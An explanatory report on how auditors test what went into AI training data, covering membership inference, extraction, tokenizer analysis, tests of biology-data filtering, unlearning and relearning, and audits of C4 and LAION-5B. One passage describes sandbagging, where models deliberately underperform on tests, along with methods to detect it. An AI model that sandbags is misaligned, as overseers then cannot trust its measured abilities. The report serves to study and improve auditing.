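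The table shows how much of two books the researchers could extract in pieces, counting passages with at least a 1 percent probability of extraction. All three models trained on both books.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89 percent | 0.38 percent |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48 percent | 0.27 percent |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40 percent | 0.34 percent |

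Llama 3.1 70B generated nearly the whole of *Harry Potter*, almost word for word, from the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. D". A tester who got that result would have no reasonable doubt that the model was trained on the book's text. But a tester who tried *Sandman Slim* on the same model, or *Harry Potter* on Pythia, would extract almost none of the text and might wrongly conclude that the book wasn't in the corpus.

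Extraction can reveal data that a developer hasn't disclosed. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google had not said whether they used Books3, but Cooper and colleagues conclude from distinctive passages that DeepSeek V1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 trained on at least parts of some of the books it contains. The passages don't show where the developers got the text. For example, the largest models all reproduced the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which many websites quote.

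The result also depends on prompt length. The researchers could extract about 12.5 percent of *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prompts. They needed a copy of each book, token probabilities from the downloaded models, and 394 days of processor time in total. They used models that continue a text, because the method works less well on chatbots.

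Famous books are an unusually easy case because the web has many copies of them and quotations from them. A dangerous laboratory protocol might appear only once or twice in a deduplicated corpus. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the documents that LiRA had flagged most confidently. Among those that really were in the training data, even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts to extract.

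### Testing thousands of documents together

*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing a whole collection of documents together, because a test that reveals little about one document may reveal more about thousands. Suppose a publisher has 10,000 articles and an unpublished draft of each. If the developer trained on none of them and the two versions are otherwise alike, the published version should have the lower loss in about 5,000 pairs, with a standard deviation of 50. If it has the lower loss in 5,200 pairs, chance is a very unlikely explanation, even though the loss reveals almost nothing about any single article.

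Testing so many documents also makes the test more sensitive to any other difference between the two groups. If final versions are slightly easier to predict because editors have polished them, the publisher could get 5,200 even if the developer never used the articles. Zhang and colleagues make this objection. Quotations elsewhere on the web are a problem here too.

Maini and colleagues propose that a trusted third party run the test using the model's token probabilities. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) presents a version that doesn't need probabilities, but this version can fail if the developer used fewer than half of the documents. This seriously limits its use for auditing a filter, because if the filter caught 60 percent of a collection of dangerous papers, the remaining 40 percent might be too few for the test to detect.

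### The order of exam questions

Tests for contamination with exam questions can avoid the need for a separate group of outside texts. A benchmark, or public test, is usually a file of questions in no meaningful order. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, reason that a model that never trained on the file should have no preference for the published order over any other. They split the file into parts and, for each part, calculate

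difference = log p(published order) − average log p(shuffled orders)

The auditor then tests whether the average difference is above zero. The auditor can set the false-positive rate in advance without retraining the model, but needs token probabilities and the original file.

To see how sensitive the test was, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on text that included ten benchmarks, each with about 500 to 1,500 questions. The test detected all seven benchmarks that appeared 10 or more times in the text and none of the three that appeared once. In a further experiment, the test became reliable when the text contained about four copies of a benchmark.

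Oren and colleagues then tested four well-known open models and found little sign of contamination. The clearest sign was in Mistral 7B on a set of science questions, with a p-value of 0.001. An uncontaminated model would show a preference that strong in about one in a thousand tests. Because they had run dozens of tests, they treat even this result cautiously.

*MEGAVERSE* (2023) reports using the same test on several multilingual benchmarks. The test flagged instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral, but not Gemma's base model. If that difference is real, the benchmark questions entered Gemma's training after pretraining, and the result doesn't contradict a claim about the pretraining corpus.

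The test also assumes the questions are in random order. If a file groups similar questions together, a model might assign the published order a higher probability even if it never trained on the file. The test can miss contamination if the corpus contained the questions reordered or paraphrased.

### What a tokenizer's merge list shows

Without running a model, an auditor can use its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, to estimate the mixture of languages and code that the developer collected. The developer builds the tokenizer before training, usually with byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts with single bytes, merges the pair that occurs most often in a body of text into a new token, and repeats this tens of thousands of times, producing an ordered list of merges. The 52nd merge in GPT-4o's tokenizer joins a semicolon to a line break, a sign that the text included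 a lot of code.

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, use the order of the merges to calculate proportions. Suppose the text is a mixture of English and Python code, with an unknown share *a* of English. In samples of equal size, pair X occurs 30 times in English and 10 times in Python, while pair Y occurs 10 times in English and 40 times in Python. If the tokenizer merged X first, X must have been at least as common as Y in the mixture:

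30a + 10(1 − a) ≥ 10a + 40(1 − a)

This means that English made up at least 60 percent of the text. A later merge might show that it made up at most 65 percent. In general, if pair m is the next merge, then for every other pair p

Σ αᵢ c(i, m) ≥ Σ αᵢ c(i, p)

Here αᵢ is the share of category i, and c(i, p) is how often pair p occurs in a sample of that category after all earlier merges. Thousands of merges produce a huge number of inequalities, and some conflict because the auditor's samples don't exactly match the developer's text. Hayase and colleagues therefore use linear programming, a standard optimization method, to find the shares that violate the inequalities least.

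The researchers tested the method on tokenizers they had built from known mixtures. For five languages, the estimated shares were typically off by about 0.02 percentage points, compared with about 20 points for random guesses. For five kinds of source, such as books, web pages and code, they were off by about 1.3 points. Accuracy depends on having suitable samples. When the researchers used Wikipedia samples to analyze tokenizers built from ordinary web text in ten languages, the typical error rose from about 0.015 points to 1.7 points.

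An auditor can estimate the mix of text used to train a tokenizer with only its merge list and sample texts. Developers of closed models often publish their tokenizers so that customers can estimate costs, although Anthropic did not publish Claude 3's. Hayase and colleagues estimate that code made up 63 percent of the training text for GPT-3.5's tokenizer and 58 percent for the first Claude models' tokenizer. They estimate that 39 percent of the training text for GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English.

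These figures describe the tokenizer's training text, which may differ from the model's. The method gives books a 23 percent share of the training text for Llama 1's tokenizer, while Meta reported 4.5 percent for the model. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on different data. For Llama 3, Meta took the first 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's tokenizer, so most of Llama 3's merge list reflects OpenAI's choices.

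Even if the two sets of data matched, a safety filter would be almost impossible to detect this way. Removing a small fraction of biology papers would hardly change which pairs of letters are common, and a developer could build the tokenizer before filtering.

### Finding a text and ruling one out

Each of these methods can miss material that was in the corpus.

| Method | Access needed | Why it could miss something |
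|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Token probabilities; for LiRA, also similar data and many reference models | The model saw the text once, or in a slightly different form |
| Canary | Token probabilities, and a string planted before collection | Cleaning removed the string, or it appeared too few times |
| Watermark | Model output, and text watermarked before collection | The watermarked text was too small a share of the corpus |
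| Extraction | Token probabilities and a copy of the text | The model didn't memorize the text, or the prompt was too short |
| Dataset inference | Token probabilities (output alone in one version), and many documents with comparable outside texts | The developer used only some of the documents |
| Question order | Token probabilities and the original file | The corpus had only one or two copies, or a different order |
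| Tokenizer analysis | Merge list and sample texts | The category was too small, or the tokenizer had separate data |

An auditor needs only one document and one convincing test result to show that a filter missed something. Showing that the filter caught everything would require every document of the targeted kind, including translations and paraphrases, and a test that detects each of them, and the auditor has neither when the corpus is private. Suppose a filter missed 100 of the documents on an auditor's list. If the auditor used a strict threshold to avoid false accusations, the test might have only a 1 percent chance of detecting each one. The auditor would then have a 37 percent chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of finding none of them. Probing a model's knowledge of a whole topic doesn't require a list, but it can't show which documents were in the corpus.

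A negative result is more informative when the tester knows how often the method succeeds. Oren and colleagues had tried their test on benchmarks they had planted in a model's training data, so they could say that the open models had probably not seen most of the benchmarks more than 2 to 10 times. Getting a similar limit for dangerous documents would require planting known examples in the training data of a comparable model, and only the developer could realistically do that for a frontier model. Even then, a limit of a few copies would not be very reassuring, because a deduplicated corpus could contain one copy of every dangerous document and stay below the limit.

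## Testing whether a topic was really filtered out

An auditor who has the model but not the corpus can test the model on a whole topic. If a developer says it removed text about dangerous virology, the auditor can ask the model virology questions. If it answers poorly, the auditor can train it on virology papers and measure how fast its answers improve, on the theory that a model recovers hidden knowledge faster than it acquires new knowledge.

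Both tests measure the model, but the developer's claim is about the corpus. To find out whether the test results are good evidence for that claim, someone has to run the tests on models whose training data they know. O'Brien and colleagues did this by training the same model with and without filtering hazardous biology out of the data.

### A model with a known filter and its unfiltered twin

The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B, one of Meta's models, to make the keyword list. The model picked out technical terms from 15,231 papers on the stand-in subjects, such as the genetics of viruses, and then confirmed that each term was relevant to biological risk. The researchers dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two of these terms.

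The strong filter deleted every flagged document, removing about 35 million pretraining documents (8.42 percent) and 9.36 percent of later-stage documents. A two-step version filtered the pretraining data the same way, but in the later stage it passed flagged documents to a classifier, which cleared nearly half of them, so this version removed 4.96 percent of later-stage documents.

On labeled test documents, the keyword list had a recall of 98 percent. Most of the targeted test documents were papers from the collection that supplied the keywords, or rewrites of them, so recall on other kinds of dangerous text could be lower. Precision was 44 percent on a test set that included ordinary web pages. More than a third of that set was targeted material, and precision would be lower in a corpus where such material is rarer. The full filter, which also used a classifier, still deleted a Wikipedia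 article about a basketball tournament canceled because of COVID-19 and a news story about oil prices.

All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion of them in pretraining. The researchers kept the totals equal by repeating a little of the remaining text for the filtered models. They could therefore attribute most of the difference between two models to the filter.

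### What the scores showed

The main test was the biology part of WMDP, which has 1,273 questions with four options each. Random guessing would score 25 percent, but always picking the longest option would score 46 percent. Three other language models got half or more of the answers right when shown only the options. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made a harder version without the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly this way. In another version, they calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the options together, and counted the most probable one as its choice.

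| Test (percent correct) | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Two-step filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, all questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| Without the guessable questions | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| With the options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The filters lowered biology scores but had little effect on general ability. Estimates of how much biology the filtered models still knew varied by test. When the answer options were hidden, the strongly filtered model did no better than guessing. On multiple-choice questions, after the guessable ones were removed, it kept 58 percent of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of its remaining lead may come from test-taking tricks that the researchers failed to exclude.

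The model scored 39.9 percent on the full public test, 15 points above chance, but a program with no biology knowledge could have scored higher by choosing the longest option. An auditor who used only this test might have mistaken the model's score for evidence that the filter had failed.

The researchers also checked whether the filtered models scored lower only because they had seen fewer exam questions. They trained an unfiltered and a filtered model further on about 99,000 multiple-choice questions from other subjects. Both improved by about 2 points on hazardous biology questions, so the gap stayed about the same.

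Auditors can't convert the scores into a removal rate. The two-step filter deleted about half as many later-stage documents as the strong filter, but its model scored 1.4 points lower on one version of the test and 2.4 points higher on another. With 868 questions, chance alone could easily produce a 1.4-point difference.

Most auditors would also lack an unfiltered version of the model for comparison. To test OpenAI's claim about gpt-oss, an auditor would need a second gpt-oss trained on unfiltered data, which only OpenAI could make. Other developers' models are a poor substitute. OLMo 2 7B, which is about the same size as the O'Brien models, scored 58.3 percent on the questions that are hard to guess. That is 15 points above the unfiltered O'Brien model, a gap about twice the size of the filter's effect on that test. O'Brien and colleagues attribute such gaps to the other models' larger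 training sets and more careful tuning.

### Other explanations for a low score

A model may do badly on hazardous biology because it is weak overall. The auditor can check this by testing related subjects. A model that does well in general biology and badly in virology probably has a more specific gap, but the developer could have produced that gap after pretraining, without filtering any training data.

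A developer can make a model appear not to know a topic by training it to refuse questions about it. An auditor testing the model through a chat interface would then measure its refusals, and perhaps those of a separate safety classifier, along with its knowledge. With an open-weight model, the auditor can avoid most refusals by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers instead of asking it to write one.

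Unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose or suppress knowledge, can also lower a model's score. O'Brien and colleagues applied a method called circuit breaking to their unfiltered model, which scrambled its internal processing of unwanted subjects. This model scored even lower on the multiple-choice questions than the filtered ones. An auditor using only that score would have judged it to have the least hazardous knowledge, even though it had trained on all the hazardous papers.

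Two further tests distinguished the filtered models from those given circuit breaking. One used 1,000 new questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written from the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered well, as the unfiltered model did. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract. If a model fails even when the prompt contains the answer, its problem is something other than missing knowledge, although a very weak model might fail too.

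This result also shows a serious limitation of filtering as a safeguard, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user pastes in or that it finds with a search tool. The researchers point out that someone with a search tool could find the information without the model, but the model might still help them understand it. An auditor testing for missing knowledge needs to turn off search first.

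In the other test, the researchers trained the models further on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. The filtered models' biology scores didn't change, but the effect of circuit breaking quickly disappeared. The articles could not have taught the circuit-broken model the answers, so its knowledge must have survived the unlearning. An auditor with the weights could run this test without handling dangerous material. Improvement after unrelated training is also better evidence of hidden knowledge than improvement after training on biology, which might be new learning.

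A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes a check borrowed from psychologists' tests for faked memory loss. Guessing on a multiple-choice test should produce a score near chance, so someone who scores much worse must be recognizing the right answers and avoiding them. On 868 four-option questions, guessing would get about 217 right, and a score below 190 would be suspicious.

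Passing this check doesn't rule out sandbagging. The same study found that small models told to do badly tended to favor certain answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers. If the correct answers are spread evenly among the positions, such a model will score close to chance, just as a model that lacked the knowledge would.

Developers can also cause this behavior by accident. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that a developer who tries to remove a dangerous ability with shallow unlearning can instead teach the model to hide it. To test detection methods for the paper, one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify which ones did.

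### How fast a model relearns

O'Brien and colleagues also trained their models further on papers about hazardous biology. The filtered models resisted relearning the material for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Auditors might conclude from this that a developer suppressed the knowledge if a model relearns it quickly, and filtered the data if the model relearns it slowly.

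The resistance was small in absolute terms. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing power needed to undo this filter would cost less than $100, assuming the attacker already has suitable papers to train on. O'Brien's team considers getting those papers the harder part, and notes that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

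Maiwald's team also showed that a model can relearn cheaply even when its developer did filter the data, so an auditor can't treat quick relearning as proof that the filter failed. They trained models of protein sequences with up to 3 billion parameters and left out viral proteins. Further training on those proteins restored the lost performance for at most about $80.

Slow relearning can be misleading too. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and compared several ways of suppressing it. The study measured how much medical text each model had to train on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on filtered documents needed 0.10 million tokens. Adding unlearning after pretraining raised this to 0.15 million.

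Researchers then tried suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining. They removed medical documents from the corpus, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. This model needed 2.09 million tokens to relearn the material, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. Because it relearned the most slowly, an auditor could easily have concluded that it had never seen medical documents, although it had processed them throughout pretraining.

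### Why complete removal doesn't guarantee slow relearning

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove that even the complete absence of information about a task doesn't determine how fast a model will learn it. A simplified version of one of their examples shows why. Suppose a model has two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*, and gives the output

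output = a × b × x

The task is to return *x*, so training has to make *a* × *b* equal 1. If the model starts with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, its output is always 0 and contains no information about *x*. Training changes each number according to how much a small change in it would reduce the error. Because *b* is 1, increasing *a* reduces the error immediately, and a single step of the right size solves the task.

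If both numbers start at 0, the output is again always 0. Changing either *a* or *b* alone leaves it at 0, so training by this method never gets started. This model can't learn the task, even though before training it gives the same answer to every question as the model that learns it at once.

Similarly, some of a large model's weights can be scaled up and others down so that the changes cancel out. This leaves every answer the same but changes how the model responds to further training. Rosati's team rescaled the strongly filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien's team had released, then trained each version on 1,173 of the WMDP biology questions and held back the other 100 for testing.

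| Version | Median updates to first reach 60 percent on the training questions | Percent correct on held-back questions after 293 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 60.0 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 225 | 42.7 |
| Filtered | 150 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn quickly | 125 | 54.0 |

After rescaling, the unfiltered model learned more slowly than the filtered one, even though it had trained on all the hazardous papers. A developer could rescale an unfiltered model before releasing it, which would make it look filtered in a relearning test. An auditor could try several rescalings and report the fastest result, but this would take more work and might still miss a rescaling that lets the model learn faster.

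Rosati and colleagues go further and call the resistance that O'Brien's team found "simply artifacts of the parameterization", meaning the way the weights represent the model. Their experiment is too small to establish that. They ran each version only three times, for 293 updates compared with up to 10,000 in the original study, and trained on exam questions instead of scientific papers. They didn't remove guessable questions, and with only 100 questions held back for testing, a gap of several points could be chance. They also didn't rescale an unfiltered model to learn quickly, so they compared the filtered model at its faster setting with the unfiltered one at its ordinary setting. They later limit their conclusion to these runs and this amount of training.

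The mathematical argument doesn't depend on those results. Another of their experiments also contradicts the simple rule that hidden knowledge always comes back faster than new knowledge is learned. They taught a very small language model to sort certain news stories by subject, then used unlearning to remove the skill. The model took an average of 252 updates to relearn it, while a copy they had never taught the skill needed only 75. However, the untaught copy was much worse at sorting the other news stories, so the two models differed in more than their history with this skill.

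Relearning tests are most useful for detecting shallow suppression, especially when the knowledge returns after training on unrelated text. They can't reliably distinguish a filtered model from one whose developer suppressed the subject during pretraining or made the weights harder to train. They also can't show that a model is weak because of a filter, since it might learn slowly for many other reasons.

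### When a filtered model scores well

If the developer claims that its model lacks dangerous knowledge, a high score is more useful than a low one because it directly contradicts the claim. If the developer claims only to have removed certain documents, a high score is harder to interpret. The filter may have missed some of them, or the model may have learned the subject from material the developer meant to keep.

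Maiwald and colleagues measured this second effect by testing how well protein models predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Without a filter, increasing the models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the correlation between predictions and laboratory results by 0.196. In models that had trained on no proteins labeled as viral, the correlation still rose by 0.071, or 36 percent as much. The larger models evidently learned something about viruses from the proteins of other organisms. This means that even if a filter removed the same documents from two models' training data, the larger model could have more of the unwanted ability.

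The same uncertainty affects an outside test of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences. Its developers had excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells from its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes training a simple program to predict the virulence of influenza viruses from Evo 2's internal activity. The program did 77 percent better than a similar one that used Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers concluded that Evo 2 had probably acquired harmful knowledge despite the filter.

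That is a reasonable warning about what people could do with Evo 2, but it is weak evidence that the filter missed viral genomes. Llama is a general language model, so a model built for DNA would probably do better. The researchers also trained the small program on virulence data they supplied. Comparing Evo 2 with a version trained with the excluded genomes would be better, because it would show how much the filter had reduced the ability.

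A small amount of text that the filter misses can also matter. *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* notes that GPT-2 learned some basic French from scattered French phrases in a corpus of English documents. A filter that judges whole documents could easily keep a long article with one dangerous paragraph.

The model might also have learned the material in a later, unfiltered stage of training, and a test of the finished model can't show when it did. O'Brien and colleagues released versions of their models from before and after the later stage, so an auditor could test both and see whether the score rose. Auditors can't make this comparison when a developer releases only the final weights.

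### Filtering parts of a document

A filter can also act on individual tokens, and *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* describes two ways to do this. Loss masking lets the model read the unwanted tokens as context but doesn't train it to predict them. Removal also replaces each of these tokens with a placeholder, so the model can't read them either.

The researchers could not mark every token in a huge corpus by hand, so they started with an interpretability tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can describe. They marked tokens that strongly activated features related to medicine, their stand-in subject, and neighboring tokens that activated them more weakly. They then used these labels to train a small classifier that could process the whole corpus with little compute. Its F1 score on web documents was 0.894, measured against the tool's imperfect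 labels.

In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering suppressed medical knowledge as effectively as document filtering did, with less damage to knowledge of biology. At 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering slowed the learning of medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have, while document filtering slowed it only as much as a 30-fold cut.

Multiple-choice exams barely showed this difference. Both kinds of filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams, where scores have almost no room to fall. An auditor who relied on those scores could therefore have mistaken a moderately effective filter for a much stronger one.

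Token filtering depends heavily on accurate labels. When the researchers changed some labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. They could compensate by marking more tokens as medical, but this removed more harmless text and made the models worse at other subjects. An auditor would therefore want to know the classifier's error rates on tokens.

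Some tokens in a dangerous passage contribute more than others to what a model learns. *Bergson* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers taught hazardous biology to O'Brien's strongly filtered model and estimated how much each token had contributed. Filtering out tokens chosen by these estimates raised the model's loss on the biology test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for tokens chosen at random. So two developers could remove the same number of tokens and have very different effects on what their models learned.

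Token filtering can leave the count of removed documents at zero. It could also make membership inference misleading, because a model might show traces of a virology paper after training only on the paper's harmless sentences. With loss masking, the full text of the paper can remain in the corpus. An auditor who searched the corpus would find the dangerous passages and might conclude that the developer had never filtered them, unless the developer also provided its record of which tokens it had masked.

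## Auditing and rebuilding corpora that have been published

An auditor who can read a corpus can check its contents directly instead of inferring them from a model's behavior. A few developers have published their corpora, and outsiders have found things in them that the developers hadn't mentioned and may not have known about.

### What outsiders found in C4

Google researchers made C4 by filtering the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. They described their filters and released the scripts but not the corpus, and running the scripts cost thousands of dollars. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) made three versions of the data publicly downloadable. The largest has 1.1 billion English pages with no further filtering. The second has the 395 million pages that passed every filter other than a blocklist of offensive words. The third is C4 itself, with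 the 365 million pages that also passed the blocklist.

Google's patent search contributed more text than any other website. More than a tenth of the patents in the corpus came from offices that require filings in a language other than English, so many of these were probably machine translations. Some patents were scans with text-recognition errors. Few readers of the filter descriptions would have expected any text from US military websites, which contributed 33.9 million tokens, or about 0.02 percent of the corpus.

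Dodge and colleagues also searched C4 for exact copies of test material, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. The corpus contained 1.9 to 24.9 percent of the answers in five sets from text-generation tests, so a model could have scored well by copying. It also contained 53.6 percent of the sentences in one test built from Wikipedia.

Figures like these depend heavily on the search method. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) looked for 13-word sequences shared between 12 tests and a sample of up to a million C4 documents. They found matches for 3.14 percent of the items in one test and less than 0.4 percent in each of the others. But a million documents is under 0.3 percent of C4, so a test question that appeared once in the corpus would almost certainly be outside the sample.

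The blocklist produced the most worrying results. It began as a list of words to keep out of a search engine's suggestions, and C4's creators dropped any page that contained one of them. Based on the counts for the two versions, this removed about 8 percent of the pages but 21 percent of the tokens, presumably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word. When the auditors grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by topic, only 31 percent fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups were about science, medicine, law or politics.

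According to a model that estimates a text's dialect, the blocklist had removed 42 percent of the pages in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent in White-aligned English. The exact percentages are uncertain because the model learned from tweets, which differ from web pages, but the gap is very large. The blocklist was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. In small samples of the removed pages, 22 percent of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36 percent of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

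C4's creators disclosed that they used a public blocklist but did not report its effect on minority dialects. Finding that effect required comparing the pages the blocklist removed with the pages it kept.

### The search for abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B consists of 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with their captions. LAION, a German nonprofit, released it in 2022, and developers used parts of it to train the Stable Diffusion image generators. The datasheet in *LAION-5B*, the paper that introduced the dataset, warns of sexually explicit, racist and abusive content and of imperfect safety tags, but it doesn't mention child sexual abuse material (CSAM). LAION later said it had applied "rigorous filters" for illegal content before the release.

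Fortune (2023) reports that the audit began with a tip from a researcher who had noticed suspicious keywords in the public captions. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory then looked for the images themselves. According to 404 Media, he started with links that LAION's classifier had marked as unsafe. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the audit covered more than 32 million entries, about 0.6 percent of the dataset.

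Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined four methods. He used ordinary hashes and Microsoft's PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash that also matches resized or compressed copies. He also used classifiers and searched for images' "nearest neighbors", the images that a model represents as most similar to them. These methods found known images and new candidates, many of which outside parties later verified. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers did not view the abuse images. They reported matches to a US clearinghouse, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could.

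The audit identified 3,226 suspected items, of which outside parties validated 1,008, as 404 Media reported. The researchers considered even this a significant undercount.

LAION withdrew the dataset on December 19, 2023, and published a cleaned version on August 30, 2024. In its announcement, LAION (2024) complained that it had learned of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist one day before Stanford released them, though Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is reasonable because anyone could still download the links in the meantime.

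To clean the dataset, LAION compared hashes of its images and links with lists from child-protection groups and from Thiel. The Canadian center's 14 million hashes produced 1,129 matches, and Thiel's 3,114 produced 1,714. The Internet Watch Foundation's 2.2 million produced 18, so an auditor with only that list would have concluded that the dataset was nearly clean. LAION removed 2,236 links in total, fewer than the sum of the matches because the lists overlapped.

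LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and argues that it refutes estimates of many thousands. It is an upper bound on working links to exact matches of images these groups knew about, because many of the links were probably dead. It doesn't cover altered copies or unreported images, and Thiel had already found some images that were missing from the lists.

LAION also avoided publishing a directory of abuse images when it gave others a way to clean their copies. The new version leaves out about 65 million links, most of them harmless. Anyone with an old copy can delete the links missing from the new one, but can't tell which of them were illegal.

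### Rebuilding GPT-2's and Llama 1's data

When a developer describes its corpus but doesn't publish it, outsiders can try to rebuild it from the description. Their attempts show how much information the description left out.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, which *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes as millions of web pages. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, OpenAI collected pages linked from Reddit posts up to December 2017 that had a score of at least 3, then removed duplicates and Wikipedia pages. It also cleaned the text with rules it didn't disclose, and it released neither the corpus nor the code.

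Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University had to invent their own extraction and filtering rules for OpenWebText, their replacement for OpenAI's WebText. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Open Web Text Corpus* (2021) records that they chose an extraction tool and a language classifier, removed documents that were more than 50 percent similar to others, and dropped any with fewer than 128 tokens. The result was about 40 GB of text, the size OpenAI had reported for WebText. The two corpora could still contain different pages, and outsiders can't compare them because WebText is still private.

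The RedPajama project tried to rebuild Llama 1's training data from Meta's report, which gave each source about a paragraph. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists the places where the team had to guess.

| Part of the corpus | What Meta's report left unclear | What the RedPajama team did |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Which five snapshots | Took one from each year from 2019 to 2023 |
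| Quality classifier | How Meta built it | Trained one on 300,000 pages that Wikipedia cites |
| Quality cut-off | The score a page needed | Chose 0.25, which gave about the same amount of text as Meta's |
| GitHub | Rules for removing poor files | Wrote rules about line length, characters and file types |
| Wikipedia | Which copy | Used the one from March 2023 |
| Books | How Meta removed duplicates | Used SimHash, a method of finding near-copies |

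Some of the differences were in details that Meta had disclosed. Meta had said that its snapshots dated from 2017 to 2020, so at least three of RedPajama's five were different. It had also said that its Wikipedia copies dated from mid-2022.

The team guessed the quality cut-off and adjusted it until the amount of text matched, so the match isn't evidence that the same pages got through. An auditor who rebuilt a safety filter by adjusting it to match a published removal rate would have the same problem.

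To see how close they had come, Weber and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on their corpus. It scored 4.1 points lower than Llama 7B on HELM, a collection of 16 tests. On another set of eight tests, the two models' averages were almost identical, but only because Llama scored unusually low on one. Llama led by an average of 2.4 points on the other seven.

The researchers attribute the gap partly to the data and partly to their equipment. They trained on a supercomputer with older processors, which forced them to use a less stable number format and a lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training). They didn't run an experiment to separate the two, so the scores show that the rebuilt corpus was good enough to train a comparable model but don't measure how much it differed from Meta's.

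### Searching open corpora and tracing outputs

Some developers now publish enough that outsiders don't need to guess. The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 with its corpus, Dolma 3, and the code that produced it. The Swiss AI Initiative published the scripts that prepare the data for its Apertus models. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, documents its experiments publicly as it runs them. In Islam and Zaman's disclosure audit, Olmo 3 and Marin scored well above every open-weight release. All the open-source releases in the audit came with training code, and none of the open-weight ones did.

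With a published corpus, an auditor can look up a particular text. Reading several trillion tokens from start to finish for every query would be far too slow, so search tools build an index first. Infini-gram, which researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI introduced in 2024, uses a suffix array. This is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted like a dictionary by the text that begins there. All copies of a phrase are next to each other in the list, and a program can find them by repeatedly cutting the list in half. The number of steps is roughly

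steps = log₂(number of positions)

which is about 42 for a corpus of 5 trillion tokens.

An auditor who wanted to know whether Dolma 3 contained a certain virology paper could search an index of the corpus for a few distinctive sentences from the paper. A match would settle the question, which membership inference usually can't do. If the search found nothing, the auditor would know only that those exact sentences were absent, and only if the index covered the version of the data that the model trained on. Someone also has to maintain the index. Dodge and colleagues planned to host theirs for C4 only until the end of 2021.

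OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute released in 2025, starts from a model's answer and looks for long passages that also appear word for word in the training data. It then shows the user the documents that contain them. If a model described a dangerous procedure, an auditor could use this to find documents that a filter should have removed. However, a match doesn't prove that the model learned the passage from that document, since it might have learned the same facts from others that use different words. An answer with no matches could still come entirely from training documents that are worded differently.

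### An independent audit of Olmo 3

The Olmo team used a program called decon to try to keep test questions out of its midtraining data. Ettinger and colleagues explain that decon samples short word sequences from each document at regular intervals and checks whether they occur in any of the tests. When it finds a match, it examines the surrounding text more closely and calculates a contamination score. The team set the cut-off score after reading many examples, and published the program with its settings.

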